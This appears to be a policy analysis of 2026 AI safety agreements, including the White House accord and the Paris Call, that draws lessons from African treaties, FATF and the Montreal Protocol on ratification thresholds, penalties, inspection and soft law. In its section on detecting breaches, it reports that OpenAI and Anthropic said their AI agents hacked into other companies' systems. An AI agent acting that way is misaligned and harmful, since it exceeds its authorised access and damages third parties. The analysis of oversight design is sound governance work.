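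President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors and to stop their tools from hacking into systems (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted deadlines, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Each is to form a safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish their work.

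On 9 November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to disclose known risks and to make sure they can shut models down, including during training and internal use. Developers will also support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Government.nl lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, whereas Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, counted six states and ten companies a day after the signing.

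In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

| Text | Governments | Companies | US | China | African governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 and the EU | None | Yes | Yes | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
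| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | 10 and the EU | 16, in a separate text | Yes | No | None |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | 20 and the European Commission | None | No | No | Kenya, South Africa |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 1 | 6 | Yes | No | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 | 9 | No | No | Sierra Leone |

The only text that both the US and China signed is the vaguest. Signing still requires little of governments. Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call without a data protection law, and South Africa's president backed mandatory testing five months after his government had to withdraw its own AI policy.

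### One subject or several

Breadth was the weakest of the eight predictors in the African cases, so they give no reason to keep an AI safety treaty narrow for its own sake.

Regional agreements give negotiators a reason to be careful about leaving the hard parts of a treaty for later. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly in September that governments should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards. Garekar compares this to the UN climate convention, in which states agree on principles and institutions first. Detailed duties normally follow in protocols, each of which needs its own ratifications. Governments ratified Africa's tariff deal within months but have been slow to ratify its four later protocols. If testing and inspection are the point of an AI treaty, they probably belong in the founding text. The evidence for this is moderately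 firm, because all four protocols followed the same pattern, but it comes from a single agreement.

### How many states, and which ones

Treaties enter into force sooner when they require fewer ratifications. The Malabo Convention received its eighth ratification about six years after adoption and its required fifteenth after almost nine, so a threshold of eight would have brought it into force nearly three years earlier.

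But a treaty that takes effect early achieves little if the most important states have not joined. The Malabo Convention took effect without Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, and an AI treaty could likewise enter into force among countries that train no advanced models. To avoid this problem, the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals required eleven ratifications from states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption. It took effect in under sixteen months. An AI treaty could similarly require ratification by states that together hold a set share of the world's computing power.

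That design gives large states a veto. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 is an extreme case, since it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. It has never taken effect because some of them, including the US and China, have not ratified it. A threshold based on computing power would be less rigid, but the US share is so large that requiring well over half of the total might let it block the treaty alone. None of the African treaties used a threshold of this kind, so they provide no evidence about which risk is worse.

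### Duties on governments or on companies

Almost every delay in Africa came at a step that a government had to take, such as sending a treaty to parliament or appointing and funding a regulator. An international body that supervised developers directly would avoid many of those steps.

The EU AI Act is the only real test. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, while most EU governments were late in naming national authorities. The Commission is not yet known to have fined anyone under those powers. It could also draw on authority that member states had handed over to the EU over decades, and no UN body has similar authority over companies.

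A more realistic arrangement makes each government responsible for the developers on its territory and lets outsiders inspect how well it supervises them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does this for money laundering controls. The evidence for this model is good in finance, but the model is untested elsewhere.

### Gains for members and penalties for outsiders

Rewards and penalties had the best record of the predictors in Africa, and a far larger body of evidence points the same way.

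Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically pooled the results of the 82 higher-quality ones. Trade and finance treaties consistently produced their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed the potential to improve results in those weaker fields.

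The finding is open to several objections.

- The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study those whose effects they can count. A security treaty that works prevents events, which are hard to count.
- Pooling treaties on torture, fishing and landmines can show that enforcement tends to help. It cannot show how much it would help with AI.
- Governments do not accept penalties at random. They may agree to them mostly for rules they already meant to keep, and the penalty then gets credit for the intention.

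The last objection is the most serious because no statistical adjustment can fully remove it. But it does not fit FATF well, since Mozambique did not choose to be grey-listed and still rewrote its money-laundering law.

Strong penalties that apply only to members also give governments a reason to stay out, an effect that a study of treaty members can miss. Few members of the African Court let individuals sue them directly, and several that once did have withdrawn that permission. FATF avoids this problem because it can also list countries that are not members. This suggests that an AI agreement should penalize non-compliance by non-members too, for example by limiting their purchases of advanced chips. The African record supports this design choice more firmly than any other, although FATF is its only case of a penalty backed by proper inspection.

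A safety treaty could also give its members access to computing power that outsiders do not get. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of AI processors to give countries a basic level of computing power. Xinhua does not report any plan to tie access to safety rules. A treaty that did so would give African finance ministers a reason to support ratification that the Malabo Convention did not provide.

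### Money and expertise for regulators

Money had little effect on whether African states passed laws, but it had more effect on what happened afterwards. Most states have a data protection law, but few have enforced one. Help with drafting was less useful than its sponsors hoped. The model law on medicines came with training and free legal help but still missed its target.

An AI safety fund would do better to pay for inspectors than for model legislation. Even the EU had only 36 people in its evaluation unit when its powers over AI models began. The President of the Republic of Finland's Call says all regions should have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and the Paris signatories plan a public repository of testing tools. Both could help a small regulator avoid building everything itself, much as African medicines regulators rely on one another's assessments. The evidence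 for funding inspectors is only suggestive, because the countries with the most active regulators also have larger economies.

### Deadlines with published review

A deadline works when someone checks whether it was met and missing it has consequences. FATF grey-listed South Africa after its parliament had passed the necessary statutes, and kept the country on the list until FATF had evidence of results. By contrast, African governments were late with their reports under the democracy charter, and most EU governments missed the AI Act's deadline for naming authorities.

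Reporting duties without consequences achieved little in every case, which is fairly strong evidence that they fail. The evidence on whether publication alone can work is weaker, because FATF combines publication with a financial threat.

The current AI texts meet neither standard. The Paris Call has no deadlines. The White House accord sets deadlines for hiring auditors but not for their conclusions, and each company reviews its own compliance before a committee of its board. A company could meet every deadline without the public learning whether its models are safe.

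### A way to update the text

An AI treaty will need frequent changes, so it needs a simple amendment procedure, unlike the Malabo Convention, where any amendment requires fifteen new ratifications. But a simple procedure is not enough, since ECOWAS left its data act unchanged for sixteen years even though its leaders could have amended it without going to national parliaments.

FATF's members can change how they evaluate countries without ratification, and they did so for the round that began in 2025. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can also skip ratification when they tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They can do this by vote if they cannot reach consensus, and the new limits legally bind every party. An AI treaty could let its members revise testing thresholds in the same way while requiring ratification for new duties.

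Fast procedures can also loosen rules, as when the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Negotiators could make it harder to relax a safeguard than to tighten one, though no case here tests that idea.

### How far the African record carries over

The largest difference is that frontier AI safety depends on very few states. Guinea-Bissau's lack of a data protection law mainly harms its own citizens, but an AI safety treaty without the US or China would not cover many of the developers it was meant for.

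Whether having few essential members helps a treaty depends on how willing those members are to join. Suppose a treaty needs two particular states, and each joins at a constant yearly rate r, independently of the other. The chance that both join within five years is (1 − e^(−5r))².

- At Malabo's rate of 3.3%, each state has a 15.2% chance of joining, and the chance that both do is about 2%.
- At the trade agreement's early rate of 42%, each has an 88% chance, and the chance that both do is about 77%.

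In reality, the US and China would not decide independently. If they negotiated the text together, they would probably both join, and otherwise each would have a reason to wait for the other. The calculation mainly shows that a treaty with fifteen willing states out of 55 may still have almost no chance if it needs two particular states.

Penalties work differently on powerful states. FATF has never listed the US, and no African treaty had a member as dominant as the US is in AI. The US and China could each retaliate against the other's measures, so a penalty between them would look more like a trade war than a FATF grey-listing. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes mistrust and competition between the two as obstacles, but also some common ground on cybersecurity and crisis management.

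Cooperation between China and the United States on AI has been limited so far. After a summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

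Breaches may also be harder to detect. Anyone can check whether Namibia has passed a data law, but if a developer ran a dangerous experiment inside its own data centre, outsiders might learn of it only from the company or an employee. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed an international pilot for reporting incidents so that countries and companies can learn from one another's failures. The pilot would help more with honest mistakes than with deliberate concealment.

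The difficulty of detecting hidden AI development does not rule out the model used by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), since money laundering is hidden too. FATF evaluators judge whether a country's supervision works, using evidence such as prosecutions and ownership records. An AI equivalent would need similar evidence, such as inspection reports and records of the computing power used in large training runs. Nobody has yet shown that governments would open such records to a rival.

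Speed also matters more for AI. If governments met Guterres's timetable and adopted a treaty in November 2027, it would enter into force around January 2029 at the pace of the African trade agreement, or in late 2036 at the pace of the Malabo Convention. Provisional application could reduce the delay. ECOWAS applied its 2006 treaty amendment provisionally from signature, before ratification, and states could do the same with an AI treaty's rules on testing and incident reports.

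### Published proposals

Most official proposals are much stronger on institutions than on consequences. Balakrishnan wants a body to set common technical standards, and cited the UN agencies for telecommunications and nuclear energy as examples. He thinks it is too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Guterres told the Security Council that governments need common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks, and that companies must be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Neither man has publicly proposed a penalty for states that stay out.

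*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, rather than companies, for meeting oversight standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones and could restrict exports of specialised chips to them. The proposal is partly modelled on FATF. It fits the African evidence best, since it penalises outsiders and judges how well governments supervise. But it shares FATF's weakness. It would work much better on a small state hosting a new developer than on the US, because few countries could do without American AI products.

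The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, proposes a coalition led by the US and China, the states that matter most, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The coalition would limit the scale of AI training. Because its members would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The proposal addresses membership and hidden breaches more directly than any official text. It would also require states to give up far more sovereignty, since each side would let the other look into its most valuable industry. The institute acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the limits less effective.

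### Whether to start with soft law

Supporters of starting with non-binding agreements can point to speed. Governments agreed the Paris Call at a single meeting, and companies could sign it alongside states, which a treaty would not allow. Common evaluation methods can develop before the legal questions are settled. FATF's Recommendations, which are soft law, changed more African statutes than any AU treaty discussed here. Hoffman and colleagues also found that effective treaties worked through socialisation and shared norms rather than slower legal processes, which suggests that making an agreement binding may add less than lawyers expect.

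Voluntary promises can also become law. The White House is considering giving its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Critics argue that promises without consequences mostly protect the people who make them. The French safety organisation CeSIA says the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the White House terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

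Evidence from Africa partly supports the critics. The SADC and ECCAS model laws on data are still voluntary more than a decade after their adoption. Many African countries have produced national AI strategies since the Continental AI Strategy, but none is known to have passed a comprehensive AI statute. Non-binding texts can even delay binding ones, as in Kenya and South Africa, where unfinished policies are holding up AI legislation.

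Most soft law does not work, as critics say, but the Financial Action Task Force's standards did because outsiders checked compliance. AI agreements can copy this. Signatories to the Paris Call could add outside checks without a treaty, for instance by letting evaluators from other countries examine how each government supervises its AI developers. The six companies in the White House accord could take a smaller step by publishing their auditors' reports.
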